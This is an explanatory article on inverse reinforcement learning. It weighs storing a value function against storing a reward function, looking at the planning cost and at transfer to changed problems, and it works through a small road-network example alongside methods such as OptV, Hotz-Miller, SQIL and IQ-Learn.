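# Learning a value function or a reward function: ease of computing a policy against transfer to new problems

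## Rewards, value functions and learning from demonstrations

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act so as to collect as much reward as possible over time. The agent can store what it has learned as a value function, which records how much reward it can expect from each situation onward. It can also store a reward function, which specifies which events are good in themselves, and use it to work out its behaviour when it has to act. A learner without a reward signal can learn either form by watching an expert, such as a human driver. The choice between them makes little difference while the agent stays in the problem where it learned, but it matters when the problem changes, for example when the roads or the destination are different.

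### Markov decision processes

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the dynamics, a reward function and a discount factor. The dynamics, or transition law, give the probability P(s′ | s, a) of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action, not on the earlier history.

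The reward function r gives the immediate payoff. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) lists three versions of it: a payoff for being in a state, for taking an action in a state, or for taking an action in a state and reaching a particular next state, r(s, a, s′). A cost is a negative reward. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

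A policy specifies which action the agent takes in each state, or the probability of each action. The value V(s) of a state under a policy is the expected discounted sum of future rewards for an agent that starts in s and follows the policy. The action-value Q(s, a) is the same sum for an agent that takes action a first and follows the policy afterwards. The advantage of the action, Q(s, a) − V(s), is the expected gain or loss from taking a in s instead of following the policy for that step.

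At least one policy is optimal, meaning that no other policy does better from any state. V and Q without further label usually refer to such a policy, and they satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · ( r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ), summed over all next states s′

V(s) = the largest Q(s, a) over all actions a

In words, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible outcomes, and the value of a state is the value of the best action there. V appears on both sides, so it can't be read off directly. The standard method is value iteration, which starts from any guess for V, computes the right-hand side for every state, uses the results as the next guess, and repeats. With γ below 1, the guesses converge to a single solution. Computing an optimal policy from a known reward and known dynamics is called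 the forward problem, or planning. The reward and the dynamics together determine the value function and the optimal policy exactly, as *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) notes, but they can't in general be recovered from the value function and the optimal policy.

Acting on stored values takes very little computation. An agent that has Q picks the available action with the highest value. An agent that has only V must look one step ahead, which also requires knowing that step's dynamics and rewards. Even the Q of a mediocre policy is useful. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) restates the standard result that acting greedily on a policy's Q does at least as well as following that policy.

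### A small road network

Five towns, A, B, C, D and G, are joined by one-way roads. Roads lead from A to B and C, from B to G, from C to D, and from D to G. Entering G gives a reward of 10, and every other step gives 0. The trip ends at G, so no reward remains after reaching it and V(G) = 0. The discount factor is 0.9. The towns are the states, the roads out of a town are the actions, and the dynamics are deterministic, since each road always leads to the same town.

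We can compute the values by working backwards from the goal. The only road from B enters G, so V(B) = 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 10, and V(D) = 10 for the same reason. The driver earns nothing on the road from C to D, so V(C) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. At A, the driver can take the road to B, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, or the road to C, which is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The best choice is B, so V(A) = 9.

| Town | Road to | Q | V of the town | Advantage |
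|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| A | C | 8.1 | 9 | −0.9 |
| B | G | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| C | D | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| D | G | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The reward function for this problem has a single rule, which gives 10 for entering G. The value function has a number for every town, and each number depends on the map. C is worth 9 instead of 10 only because D lies between it and the goal, and its value would be different if the discount factor were 0.8.

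### Policies that are random to a degree

Strictly optimal policies are awkward for anyone who wants to learn from behaviour. Several may tie, and each gives probability zero to every inferior action, so a single wrong turn by a human driver is impossible under the model. A common repair is to suppose that the agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random its choices are. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the equations that follow from this assumption. They look like the Bellman equation with a softer maximum:

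Vsoft(s) = log Σ exp Qsoft(s, a), summed over all actions a

Qsoft(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · ( r(s, a, s′) + γ Vsoft(s′) ), summed over all next states s′

probability of a in s = exp( Qsoft(s, a) − Vsoft(s) )

The exponent in the last line is the soft advantage. The resulting policy is called entropy-regularised, or soft. It assigns higher probability to better actions and nonzero probability to every action. For γ below 1, each reward function has exactly one such policy.

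In the road network, the values of B, C and D do not change, because only one road leaves each of these towns and the logarithm undoes the exponential. The soft value at A is log(e⁹ + e^8.1), or about 9.34, made up of 8.74 in expected reward and an entropy bonus of 0.60. The driver takes the road to B with probability 0.71 and the road to C with probability 0.29.

Unlike a strictly optimal driver, a soft driver responds to the size of the reward. If the reward for entering G rose to 100, the strictly optimal driver would take the same route as before, but the gap between the two roads would grow from 0.9 to 9, and the soft driver would go by C about once in 8,000 trips. How often an expert errs is therefore evidence about the size of the expert's rewards.

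### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

In the forward problem somebody supplies the reward, but often nobody can. Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, a lecture at Brown University, asks what you are optimising when you ride a bicycle. Abbeel and Ng discuss motorway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, lane changes, a slight preference for the middle lane and much else. They write that they drive competently but could not state the weights they give these factors.

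Russell (1998) posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*: given observations of an agent's behaviour and a model of its environment, find the reward function that the agent is optimising. The learner assumes that the expert acts optimally, or softly optimally, under some unknown reward, and looks for a reward that explains the demonstrations. Arora and Doshi describe an early success in helicopter flight. Researchers inferred an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights, then used the inferred reward to train a remote-controlled helicopter to perform advanced manoeuvres.

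The difficulty is that demonstrations leave the reward wide open, and the road network is small enough to show by how much. Suppose an expert drives from A to B to G, and let the unknown rewards for entering the four towns be b, c, d and g. The route by B is worth b + 0.9g. The route by C is worth c + 0.9d + 0.81g. The expert's choice is optimal whenever

b + 0.09g ≥ c + 0.9d

and that single inequality is all that the demonstration reveals about four unknown numbers. The true reward satisfies it (g = 10, the rest zero). So does a reward of 1 for entering B and nothing for G. So does zero everywhere, under which every route is optimal. Even a penalty of 10 for reaching the goal fits, provided that entering B pays 1, because on this map every route ends at G anyway. A soft expert reveals somewhat more. From many trips the learner can estimate the odds of 0.71 to 0.29, whose logarithm is 0.9,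 and the inequality becomes an equation: b + 0.09g − c − 0.9d = 0.9. That is still one equation in four unknowns.

Ng and Russell gave the general form of this condition in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), for rewards R(s) that depend on the state alone. Oh goes through the proof in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, part of his robotics lectures. It starts from the Bellman equation. R(s) is the same for every action in s, so it cancels when actions are compared, and the expert's action is optimal exactly when the expected value of the next state is at least as high as under any other action. Once the dynamics and the expert's policy are fixed, state values are a linear function of R, so the condition becomes a list of linear inequalities in R, each of which involves the dynamics.

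Most methods restrict the form of the reward to narrow the set of possible rewards. The most common choice is a linear reward, r(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) is a list of features, or measured properties of the state, and w is a list of weights. For driving, a feature might record whether the car has just hit another car. A policy's feature expectations, μ, are the expected discounted totals of each feature under that policy. Because the reward is linear, the value of the policy is w · μ. In the road network, with "enters G" as the only feature, the route by B has μ = 0.9 and the route by C has μ = 0.81. With a weight of 10, the values of the two routes are 9 and 8.1, as before.

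Abbeel and Ng's method searches for a policy whose feature expectations lie within ε of the expert's. The value of such a policy differs from the expert's by at most ε under every weight vector of length 1 or less, including the unknown true one. The algorithm alternates between two steps. It finds the weights under which the expert beats all policies found so far by the widest margin, then solves the forward problem for those weights to get a new policy. It stops when the margin is small. Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that the final weights may not be the expert's. Their guarantee concerns behaviour, and it holds only in the environment of the demonstrations, because feature expectations depend on the dynamics.

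A learner could also skip the reward and copy the expert's actions directly, which is called behavioural cloning. Copying needs no planning and no model of the environment, but it is weak in states the expert never visited. In Abbeel and Ng's comparison of methods on a 128 by 128 grid, the simplest copying method repeats the expert's action in cells on the recorded routes and moves at random everywhere else. A reward learner can plan in unvisited cells too, as long as it has estimated the weights of their features. The number of demonstrations that suffices for Abbeel and Ng's guarantee therefore grows slightly faster than in proportion to the number of features, and it does not depend on the number of states.

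### Three kinds of transfer

Transfer means using what an agent learned in one problem to act well in another. The word covers quite different kinds of change between problems, and authors often mean only one.

The dynamics may change while the reward stays the same, as when a road closes or a robot's joints wear. Most of the literature on learned rewards addresses this case. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* instead defines a new task as a new reward function in the same MDP. On the road network, a driver might now have a delivery for D. The layout may also change, adding new states, such as a town on the map. Arora and Doshi expect a learner to extend a reward to the added states, whereas it may have to discard a policy if those states matter much. The discount factor can change as well, though fewer authors consider it.

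*Lifetime policy reuse and the importance of task capacity* (2021) derives bounds for an agent that keeps its policy fixed when the reward or the dynamics change. If only the reward changes, the agent visits each state as often as before, so it can lose only where the reward has fallen in states that it visits. If those visits are rare, a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal. If the dynamics change, the agent visits states with different frequencies and may end up in states where its policy was already poor.

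A claim about transfer also has to specify what level of performance counts as success. *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering* (2022) measures agents' performance on the new task before any training there and after a fixed amount of training. Researchers usually test a learned reward indirectly, by planning with it in the new problem and scoring the resulting policy by the expert's true reward. Comparing the learned and true rewards numerically would be misleading, because doubling every reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged, while a small error in one crucial state may ruin it.

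### The claim that the reward is the best description of a task

IRL began with a claim about transfer. According to Arora and Doshi, Russell proposed in 1998 that the reward is inherently more transferable than the observed agent's policy. They explain that a slight change in the environment, such as in the noise of the transitions, can make a policy unusable with no straightforward way to revise it, while the reward stays the same. Ng and Russell made a stronger claim in 2000, calling the reward, as opposed to the policy, "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted by Jordan Alexander in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, 2018).

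That wording does not mention the value function. Abbeel and Ng added it four years later, when they wrote "rather than the policy or the value function", and they called the whole idea a presupposition on which reinforcement learning rests. The addition matters because a value function lies somewhere between a reward, which specifies a goal, and a policy, which specifies what to do. It contains the goal, but already combined with one particular environment. *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering* notes that value functions depend on every part of the MDP, so a change in a few states can alter Q in every state.

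For large problems, it is easy to accept that a reward function describes a task more succinctly than a policy or value function does. Abbeel and Ng divided their 16,384 cells into 64 blocks and gave about one block in ten a positive reward, so six or seven numbers describe the task. A policy needs a direction for every cell, and a value function needs a number for every cell. They designed the grid this way, so it illustrates the claim but doesn't test it. In the five-town network, however, the policy is the shortest description, since it is a single instruction to turn towards B at A.

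Some tasks cannot be defined by any reward of this kind. Ho, Littman and colleagues proved this for several notions of "task", including a set of acceptable behaviours. For example, suppose a driver should turn the same way at every junction, either always left or always right. If a reward makes both policies optimal, then left and right are each optimal at every junction, so a driver who mixes them is also optimal. A reward could express the rule only if the driver's state included a memory of earlier turns. This is a minor restriction for most tasks that people actually pose, but it makes "definition of the task" a slight overstatement.

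An agent that stores Q can act without planning. At A, the driver compares 9 with 8.1 and picks the action with the higher value. These values can be relied on only while the roads, payoffs and discount factor behind them stay the same. An agent that stores r has to solve the Bellman equation before it can act in a new problem, and it needs the new dynamics to do so, but its reward function may still be correct there.

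A reward that a designer wrote down very likely still applies when the dynamics change. A reward inferred from behaviour is only one of many that fit that behaviour, and *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that this makes its use under new dynamics uncertain. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of models of the expert, the learned reward is not guaranteed to have the right optimal policies under even slightly different dynamics. We therefore need to establish how much planning a learner avoids by storing values, and under what conditions a learned reward justifies the planning it requires.

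## Learning the value function directly to avoid repeated planning

An agent that is given a reward function plans only once per problem, but one that infers the reward from demonstrations usually plans many times, because most methods plan again after every change to the reward. Several groups have avoided this by learning values from the demonstrations and computing the reward afterwards, or by not using a reward.

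### Reading a policy off Q, V and r

In a problem with N states and M actions in each state, an agent with Q chooses an action by comparing M numbers. An agent with V needs a one-step lookahead, which takes up to M × N multiplications because each action may lead to any of the N states.

An agent with only a reward function r must first solve the forward problem of computing a policy from r. One sweep of value iteration updates every state once. For each of N states and M actions, the agent averages over up to N next states, so a sweep takes on the order of MN² operations. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* adds that sweeps take fewer operations when each action can lead to only a few states.

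The number of sweeps depends mainly on the discount factor. Littman, Dean and Kaelbling (2013) give the standard argument in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems*. Each sweep multiplies the largest error in V by at most γ, so after n sweeps the error is at most 2Rγⁿ/(1 − γ), where R is the size of the largest reward. Shrinking the error a thousandfold takes 66 sweeps when γ is 0.9 and 688 when γ is 0.99. The road network needs only two sweeps because it has no loops and every trip to G is short.

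Consider a grid of 128 by 128 cells with four moves per cell, where each move can end in any of five cells and γ is 0.99.

| Stored function | What the agent computes before it acts | Dynamics needed | Operations on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | the largest of M numbers | none | 4 |
| V | one step of lookahead per action | for the current step | about 20 |
| r | values for the whole problem, by repeated sweeps | everywhere | about 225 million |

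The last figure is for computation the agent does only once. After planning, it can keep the resulting Q and choose actions with as little computation as any other agent that has Q.

Littman and colleagues also give a three-state example in which slow convergence affects the choice of action. One action has no immediate penalty but leads to a state where the agent incurs a penalty of 1 at every later step. The other incurs a single immediate penalty of γ²/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.9, the discounted totals are 9 and 8.1, so the second action is better. Value iteration started from zero at first counts only a few of the later penalties, so it ranks the first action higher for about 22 sweeps. With γ at 0.99, the wrong ranking lasts for about 460 sweeps.

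Finding an exactly optimal policy can take far longer still. *The Value Iteration Algorithm is Not Strongly Polynomial for Discounted Dynamic Programming* (2013) constructs problems in which the number of sweeps grows exponentially with the number of actions. This matters little in practice, because a nearly optimal policy is good enough. Feinberg and He (2020), in *Strong Polynomiality of the Value Iteration Algorithm for Computing Nearly Optimal Policies*, prove that the number of operations needed to find one is polynomial in the number of state-action pairs when the discount factor, reward size and tolerance ε are fixed. *Near-Optimal Time and Sample Complexities for Solving Discounted Markov Decision Process* (2018) lists the total as about N²M · log(1/((1 − γ)ε)) / (1 − γ). Randomised versions are faster when there are very many states. *Variance Reduced Value Iteration and Faster Algorithms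 for Solving Markov Decision Processes* (2017) removes the factor 1/(1 − γ) from the N²M term but adds a separate term that grows with 1/(1 − γ)³.

### The planning loop in inverse reinforcement learning

Demonstrations consist of actions, and a soft expert's action probabilities depend on Q. To check a candidate reward against the demonstrations, the learner therefore has to compute Q from that reward by solving the forward problem. If the fit is poor, the learner changes the reward a little and has to compute Q again.

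Maximum causal entropy IRL, which Gleave and Toyer derive, works this way. In each round, the learner solves exactly for the soft policy under the current reward weights, compares the policy's feature expectations with the expert's, and takes a single gradient step on the weights to narrow the gap. Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates*, count two demanding computations per round, one for the soft values and one for how often the resulting policy visits each state. On the grid above, 200 gradient steps would take about 45 billion operations for the values alone. A learner can save sweeps by starting each round from the previous round's values, but it still has to plan each time. According to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), most IRL algorithms still alternate between two coupled steps of this sort.

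Dvijotham and Todorov (2010), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, considered this loop the main obstacle to using IRL on physical systems. They thought the reward was easy to write down, at least for movement, although the usual motive for IRL is that people can't do this. For walking, a sensible cost is to keep the body's centre of mass off the ground, move towards the goal at a certain speed, and save energy. But nobody could compute a good controller for a realistic body from such a cost. A method that learns from data because planning is too hard gains little if it has to plan in its inner loop. They also described the helicopter work less favourably than Arora and Doshi did, saying that Abbeel's group tried apprenticeship learning, gave up, and recorded reference trajectories from human pilots instead.

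### Linearly-solvable problems

To avoid repeated planning, Dvijotham and Todorov inferred the value function and then computed the cost from it by a formula. Control engineers had long done something similar without data. They designed a function, treated it as an optimal value function, and worked out the cost for which it would be optimal.

The method requires the problem to be a linearly-solvable MDP, a class Todorov had introduced earlier. Each state has a cost q(s) of zero or more. The system also has passive dynamics p(s′ | s), its transition probabilities when nobody controls it. The controller chooses the next-state probabilities π(s′ | s) directly, rather than choosing from a list of actions. It may choose any distribution that gives zero probability to moves that are impossible under p. The control cost is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between π and p, which is the average of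 log(π/p) under π. This cost is zero if the controller leaves the system alone and grows as π departs from p.

Let v(s) be the lowest expected total cost from s onwards. It corresponds to −V in the earlier notation. The Bellman equation is

v(s) = q(s) + the minimum over π of Σ π(s′ | s) · [ log( π(s′ | s) / p(s′ | s) ) + v(s′) ]

Now define the desirability of a state as z(s) = exp(−v(s)), which is high where the remaining cost is low. The bracket becomes log( π(s′ | s) / (p(s′ | s) z(s′)) ), and its average is smallest when π is proportional to the denominator. The optimal policy is therefore

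π(s′ | s) = p(s′ | s) z(s′) / Σ p(y | s) z(y), summed over all next states y

The controller takes the passive probabilities, multiplies each by the desirability of the place it leads to, and rescales. Substituting this policy back into the Bellman equation removes the minimum:

z(s) = exp(−q(s)) · Σ p(s′ | s) z(s′)

This equation is linear in z, hence the name. In problems that end at a goal, ordinary linear algebra solves it.

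We can use the road network as an example if we drop the discount and the reward of 10, charge a cost of 1 in every town except G, and have the passive driver toss a coin at A. Then v(B) = 1 and v(C) = 2, so z(B) is 0.368 and z(C) is 0.135. The optimal driver goes to B with probability 0.368 / (0.368 + 0.135), or 0.73.

*Linearly Solvable Optimal Control* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2012) shows that such a problem is equivalent to an MDP with deterministic dynamics and an entropy bonus, which is why it resembles the soft driver of the previous section. Its Bellman equation has the same logarithm of a sum of exponentials, with the signs reversed because it uses costs rather than rewards.

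They also state that this form requires noise and control to be interchangeable, meaning that anything the controller can bring about could also happen by chance, however unlikely, and vice versa. For example, a gust of wind must be able to move a car in any way that steering can. The state cost can take any form, but the control cost has a fixed form. It is higher for outcomes that are rarer under the passive dynamics, so more noise lowers the control cost. With a discount factor, the equation for z is no longer linear, although the inverse method below still works.

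Dvijotham and Todorov argue that an ordinary MDP is no more natural than this form as a model of physical systems, which have continuous actions and move by themselves. This is their answer to critics who might object that people set out to solve a different problem. They also show how to convert an ordinary MDP into this form if the cost splits into an unknown state cost and a known action cost, and if each state has as many actions as possible next states. They don't guarantee the quality of the approximation, so its usefulness has to be tested empirically.

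### Learning the value first or the cost first

Suppose that the learner has observed many transitions from s to s′ made by an optimal controller, and knows the passive dynamics. The optimal policy is an explicit function of z, so the learner can write down the probability of the data for any candidate z. Expressed in terms of v, the negative log-likelihood, apart from a constant, is

L(v) = Σ a(s′) v(s′) + Σ b(s) · log Σ p(s′ | s) exp(−v(s′))

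Here a(s′) counts the observed arrivals in s′ and b(s) counts the departures from s. Dvijotham and Todorov's algorithm, OptV, minimises L over v. Each term is either linear or a logarithm of a sum of exponentials, so L is convex and has no false minima. L is not convex when written in terms of z, and they found that version slower and prone to local minima. At the minimum, the observed arrivals in every state equal the arrivals that the fitted policy would produce from the expert's departures. The learner can check this with single steps, so it never has to plan.

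Once it has v, the learner obtains the cost by rearranging the Bellman equation. For problems that end at a goal,

q(s) = v(s) + log Σ p(s′ | s) exp(−v(s′))

One pass over the states is enough. OptV is the same for discounted, undiscounted and average-cost problems, and only this last step differs.

Dvijotham and Todorov write that the policy determines the cost and value functions uniquely in this class, unlike in ordinary MDPs. This claim is too strong for a sparse map. If 731 of 1,000 drivers take the road from A to B, the learner can infer that v(C) exceeds v(B) by log(731/269), or 1.0, which is the correct difference. But no junction offers a choice between D and another destination, so the learner can't determine v(D) or, as a result, the cost of C. The grids in their tests allow diagonal moves, so the choices available in neighbouring cells overlap and the comparisons connect values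 across the whole grid.

The learner could also search over the cost q, a variant Dvijotham and Todorov call OptQ. The likelihood is convex in q as well, but evaluating it requires z, so the learner has to solve the forward problem again for each candidate q. With a separate number for each state, OptV and OptQ give identical answers. If the learner describes v or q with a limited set of features, the answers generally differ, because the formula that links v and q is not linear. For a cost built from features, Dvijotham and Todorov recommend learning v first and then fitting the cost features to the recovered q by linear regression.

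OptQ is interesting mainly for what it revealed about maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008. They derived it as a way to estimate a probability distribution over whole trajectories, choosing the distribution with the highest entropy among those that match the expert's visit counts. That distribution gives each trajectory a probability proportional to exp(−total q). It was unclear which decision problem, if any, the expert was assumed to be solving.

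The proof that settles this is short. In a linearly-solvable MDP, multiply the optimal policy's probabilities along a trajectory. Each step contributes p(s′ | s) z(s′) divided by Σ p(y | s) z(y), and by the linear Bellman equation that sum equals z(s) exp(q(s)). The factors of z cancel between neighbouring steps, and what remains is

probability of the trajectory = (its passive probability) × exp(−total q) / z(start)

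If the passive dynamics are uniform, this is the maximum-entropy distribution, so maximum-entropy IRL is OptQ restricted to uniform passive dynamics. The recursion in the inner loop of maximum-entropy IRL is equivalent to solving the forward problem. Dvijotham and Todorov think the restriction is a disadvantage in physical systems, where a good controller uses the way a leg or a pendulum swings by itself.

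### Tests on grids and a pendulum

Dvijotham and Todorov compared OptV with three earlier methods by Ng and Russell, Abbeel and Ng, and Syed and colleagues. The first test used a grid with obstacles, which they formulated as an ordinary MDP and then converted. A move succeeded with probability 0.9, and the discount factor was 0.5. All methods received the exact visit frequencies of the optimal policy, as if from unlimited data.

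OptV was the fastest method at every grid size. OptQ, which is equivalent to maximum-entropy IRL here, produced the same result about 20 times more slowly. The OptV policy's cost was 6% above the optimum on the grid of size 9 and 0.3% above it on the grid of size 40. Abbeel and Ng's method and that of Syed and colleagues recovered the optimal policy exactly, but more slowly, and they don't recover a value function. OptV's value function was close to the true one, while Ng and Russell's method produced a quite different one. The discount factor of 0.5 made planning unusually easy, since ten sweeps of value iteration shrink the error a thousandfold. OptV's advantage over methods that plan by value iteration should therefore grow with longer horizons.

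In the second test, the controller had to bring a pendulum upright, with position and velocity divided into a 70 by 70 grid. OptV's policy had an average cost of 13.06 and was indistinguishable from the optimal one. The average cost was 41.15 for Abbeel and Ng's method and 57.21 for Syed and colleagues' method, and both took far longer. The setup favoured OptV, because the pendulum problem has the linearly-solvable form by construction, while the other two methods had to work with coarse lists of actions, 10 for Abbeel and Ng's and 70 for Syed and colleagues'.

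A third task is more informative about practice, because the learner had only 12,000 observed transitions. The pendulum had to keep swinging at constant speed. OptV did quite poorly when it learned a separate value for each state. It recovered the value function well when it described v with ten smooth bumps and fitted their positions and widths to the data. OptV therefore avoids the planning loop, but a person or an algorithm has to find good features for v.

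Features for a cost ("hit another car") are usually easier to think of than features for a long-run value. Dvijotham and Todorov reply that a method with a planning loop needs both kinds of features in any large problem, since its planner has to approximate values or policies too. That is a fair point as long as the environment stays the same, but Sanghvi and colleagues mention that value parameters may not carry over to a new environment.

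The linear form also speeds up ordinary planning. In the 2012 chapter, Dvijotham and Todorov describe a standard benchmark in which a car must cross a valley and park on a hill. Solving the linear equation by iteration was 10 times faster than policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, and 100 times faster than value iteration. All three methods produced equally good controllers. A reward learner that works within the linearly-solvable class therefore spends less time on repeated planning.

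### Conditional choice probabilities in economics

Economists had faced the same loop two decades earlier. They study dynamic discrete choices, such as when to replace a bus engine or change jobs, and try to infer the payoffs behind them. In their model, which has no entropy bonus, the decision maker optimises perfectly, but each option carries a random shock that only the decision maker observes. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that if the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution of the right scale, this model has the same Q and the same choice probabilities as the soft policy, so the two are indistinguishable from records of states and choices.

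Rust's nested fixed-point algorithm (1987) fits this model by searching for payoffs and solving for the soft values at every step. Sanghvi and colleagues show that the algorithm is equivalent to maximum causal entropy IRL when the reward is linear in its features.

Hotz and Miller found a way around the inner loop in 1993. They first estimate the expert's policy directly from the data, for instance by counting how often the expert takes each action in each state. These frequencies are the conditional choice probabilities. Call the estimate π̂. The value of each action under a candidate reward then follows from

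Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · the average of [ Q(s′, a′) − log π̂(a′ | s′) ]

with the average taken over next states s′ and over actions a′ drawn from π̂. The equation contains no maximum, hard or soft, because π̂ already fixes what happens later. Q is therefore a linear function of r. The learner computes once how often each state follows each state-action pair under π̂, and after that, every new candidate reward takes only a matrix multiplication. If π̂ is exactly the expert's soft policy and r is the true reward, the resulting Q is exact too, since Q(s′, a′) − log π̂(a′ | s′) then equals the soft value of s′ for every action.

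With limited data, π̂ is only approximate. Aguirregabiria and Mira's 2002 refinement uses the soft policy under the fitted reward as a new π̂ and repeats the procedure. It usually converges in fewer than ten rounds, and it reaches the nested fixed-point solution if the first estimate was close enough.

Sanghvi and colleagues timed the methods on a 64 by 64 grid scattered with coloured objects. Maximum causal entropy IRL trained for 10,699 seconds, or almost three hours, while Hotz and Miller's method took 104 seconds and its repeated version took 341. Across all the problems they timed, the speed-ups ranged from 7 to 103 times and were largest on the largest grid.

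Avoiding repeated planning has a drawback when demonstrations are scarce. In a grid whose cells are path, obstacle or goal, maximum causal entropy IRL did well with few trajectories, while both fast methods did poorly. Maximum causal entropy IRL uses the demonstrations only to estimate three feature totals, which takes only a few trajectories. The fast methods need the expert's choice probabilities throughout the state space. The difference disappeared with more data, and also when the features were uninformative. In a task where a car has to climb a hill and every state had its own feature, all methods performed badly until they had about 400 trajectories.

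Hotz and Miller's method learns a reward without repeated planning. It uses the expert's behaviour in place of a solution to the forward problem, and it can discard the values once it has the reward. So the computation that repeated planning requires is not in itself a reason to store values instead of a reward.

### Learning Q from demonstrations

Large problems with images or robot joints have too many states for such tables, so researchers favour learning Q, which neural networks can represent. The simplest method is to choose Q so that the soft policy it implies makes the expert's actions probable, which amounts to behavioural cloning. This method doesn't use the dynamics, so Q can take arbitrary values in states that the expert never visited, as Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2019) point out in *SQIL*. Q therefore gives an agent that drifts off the expert's path no reliable guidance on how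 to return.

SQIL (soft Q imitation learning) fixes this with a very crude reward. The learner stores the expert's steps in memory with a reward of 1 and adds its own steps with a reward of 0 as it explores. It then runs ordinary soft Q-learning, which adjusts Q until the soft Bellman equation holds on the stored steps. Half of each batch comes from the expert. The Bellman equation spreads value backwards from the demonstrated steps to the states that lead to them, so when a car has left the demonstrated line, the actions that bring it back have high Q.

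The agent's own steps keep a reward of 0 even when they are as good as the expert's, so the effective reward for imitation decreases during training. Equal sampling keeps it from falling below one half at the default setting, and Reddy and colleagues advise stopping once the Bellman error has settled. They showed that SQIL is closely related to behavioural cloning with a penalty on the size of the rewards implied by Q. In their tests on video games and simulated robots, it outperformed plain cloning and was competitive with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a classifier to distinguish the expert from the learner and uses its output as a reward. However, SQIL's rewards of 1 and 0 only mark what the expert did and do not describe the task.

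Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, get both a policy and a reward from a single learned Q. The policy is the usual soft one. For the reward they turn the soft Bellman equation around:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · E[ V(s′) ], with V(s′) = log Σ exp Q(s′, a′)

The inverse Bellman step recovers the immediate reward by subtracting the discounted value of the next state from Q. In the road network, Q for the road from A to B is 9 and V(B) is 10, so the reward is 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. For the road from B to G, the reward is 10 − 0.9 × 0 = 10, and both results match the true rewards.

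Garg and colleagues prove that the step is one-to-one: every Q corresponds to exactly one reward, and every reward to one Q. The search for a reward can therefore become a search for Q. In its original form the search has two levels. The learner looks for a reward under which the expert outperforms every other policy, and for each candidate reward it must find the best competing policy. For a given Q, the best competitor is simply the soft policy of that Q, so the inner search disappears. What remains is to maximise

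E[ φ( Q(s, a) − γ E[V(s′)] ) ] over the expert's steps − (1 − γ) · E[ V(s₀) ] over starting states s₀

The first term favours a high implied reward on the expert's steps. The second penalises a high starting value, which is the return that the best soft policy could achieve. The function φ discourages extreme rewards, for example by subtracting a multiple of their square. The objective is concave in Q, so with a table of values it has a single best solution. With continuous actions, the learner can't compute the sum in V exactly and has to train an explicit policy alongside Q, so training again involves some alternation between updating the two.

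With a single demonstration, IQ-Learn scored 5,227 on a simulated humanoid, compared with 5,313 for the expert, 645 for ValueDICE (another method that learns Q) and 233 for GAIL. On the Atari games that Garg and colleagues tried, IQ-Learn's scores were three to seven times those of earlier methods such as SQIL.

Garg and colleagues also report an encouraging correlation of 0.99 between recovered and true rewards on a hopping robot, but they measured it in the environment where the method learned. Behaviour alone doesn't determine Q. If we add 1 to Q at B, where there is only one road, the driver acts as before, but the inverse Bellman step now gives 11 for entering G from B and −0.9 for the road from A to B. The penalty φ selects one of these rewards, but not necessarily the expert's. Garg and colleagues list as a limitation that the recovered rewards depend on the dynamics, so they can't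 be used straightforwardly in a changed environment.

*Data-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Linear Systems with Model Uncertainty* (2026) replaces the loop with a single convex program for systems with linear dynamics. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) starts from a diffusion model of the expert's policy and trains each component once. For a soft expert, log π and Q have the same gradient with respect to the action, so the learner can fit Q to these gradients and then extract a reward.

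### What the learner has to be able to represent

A value function makes a policy faster to compute, and it may also be simpler than the expert's policy. If it is simpler, a small model could learn the value function even when it could not learn to copy the expert. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) examines when this advantage is real.

Their learner chooses from a fixed class of functions, such as those a network of a certain size can compute. They ask what follows if the class contains the true reward, the expert's Q-function, or the expert's policy. They also distinguish an offline learner, which gets a fixed set of expert trajectories, from an interactive learner, which can act in the environment and ask what the expert would do in the states it reaches. Neither observes rewards, and success means earning nearly as much reward as the expert in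 the same environment.

A policy can be complicated for reasons unrelated to reward. The expert may break ties between equally good actions in an elaborate way, or react to irrelevant details of what it sees. Viano and colleagues construct problems with many such details. In these problems, any class guaranteed to contain the expert's policy must be exponentially large, while a two-dimensional class is enough for Q.

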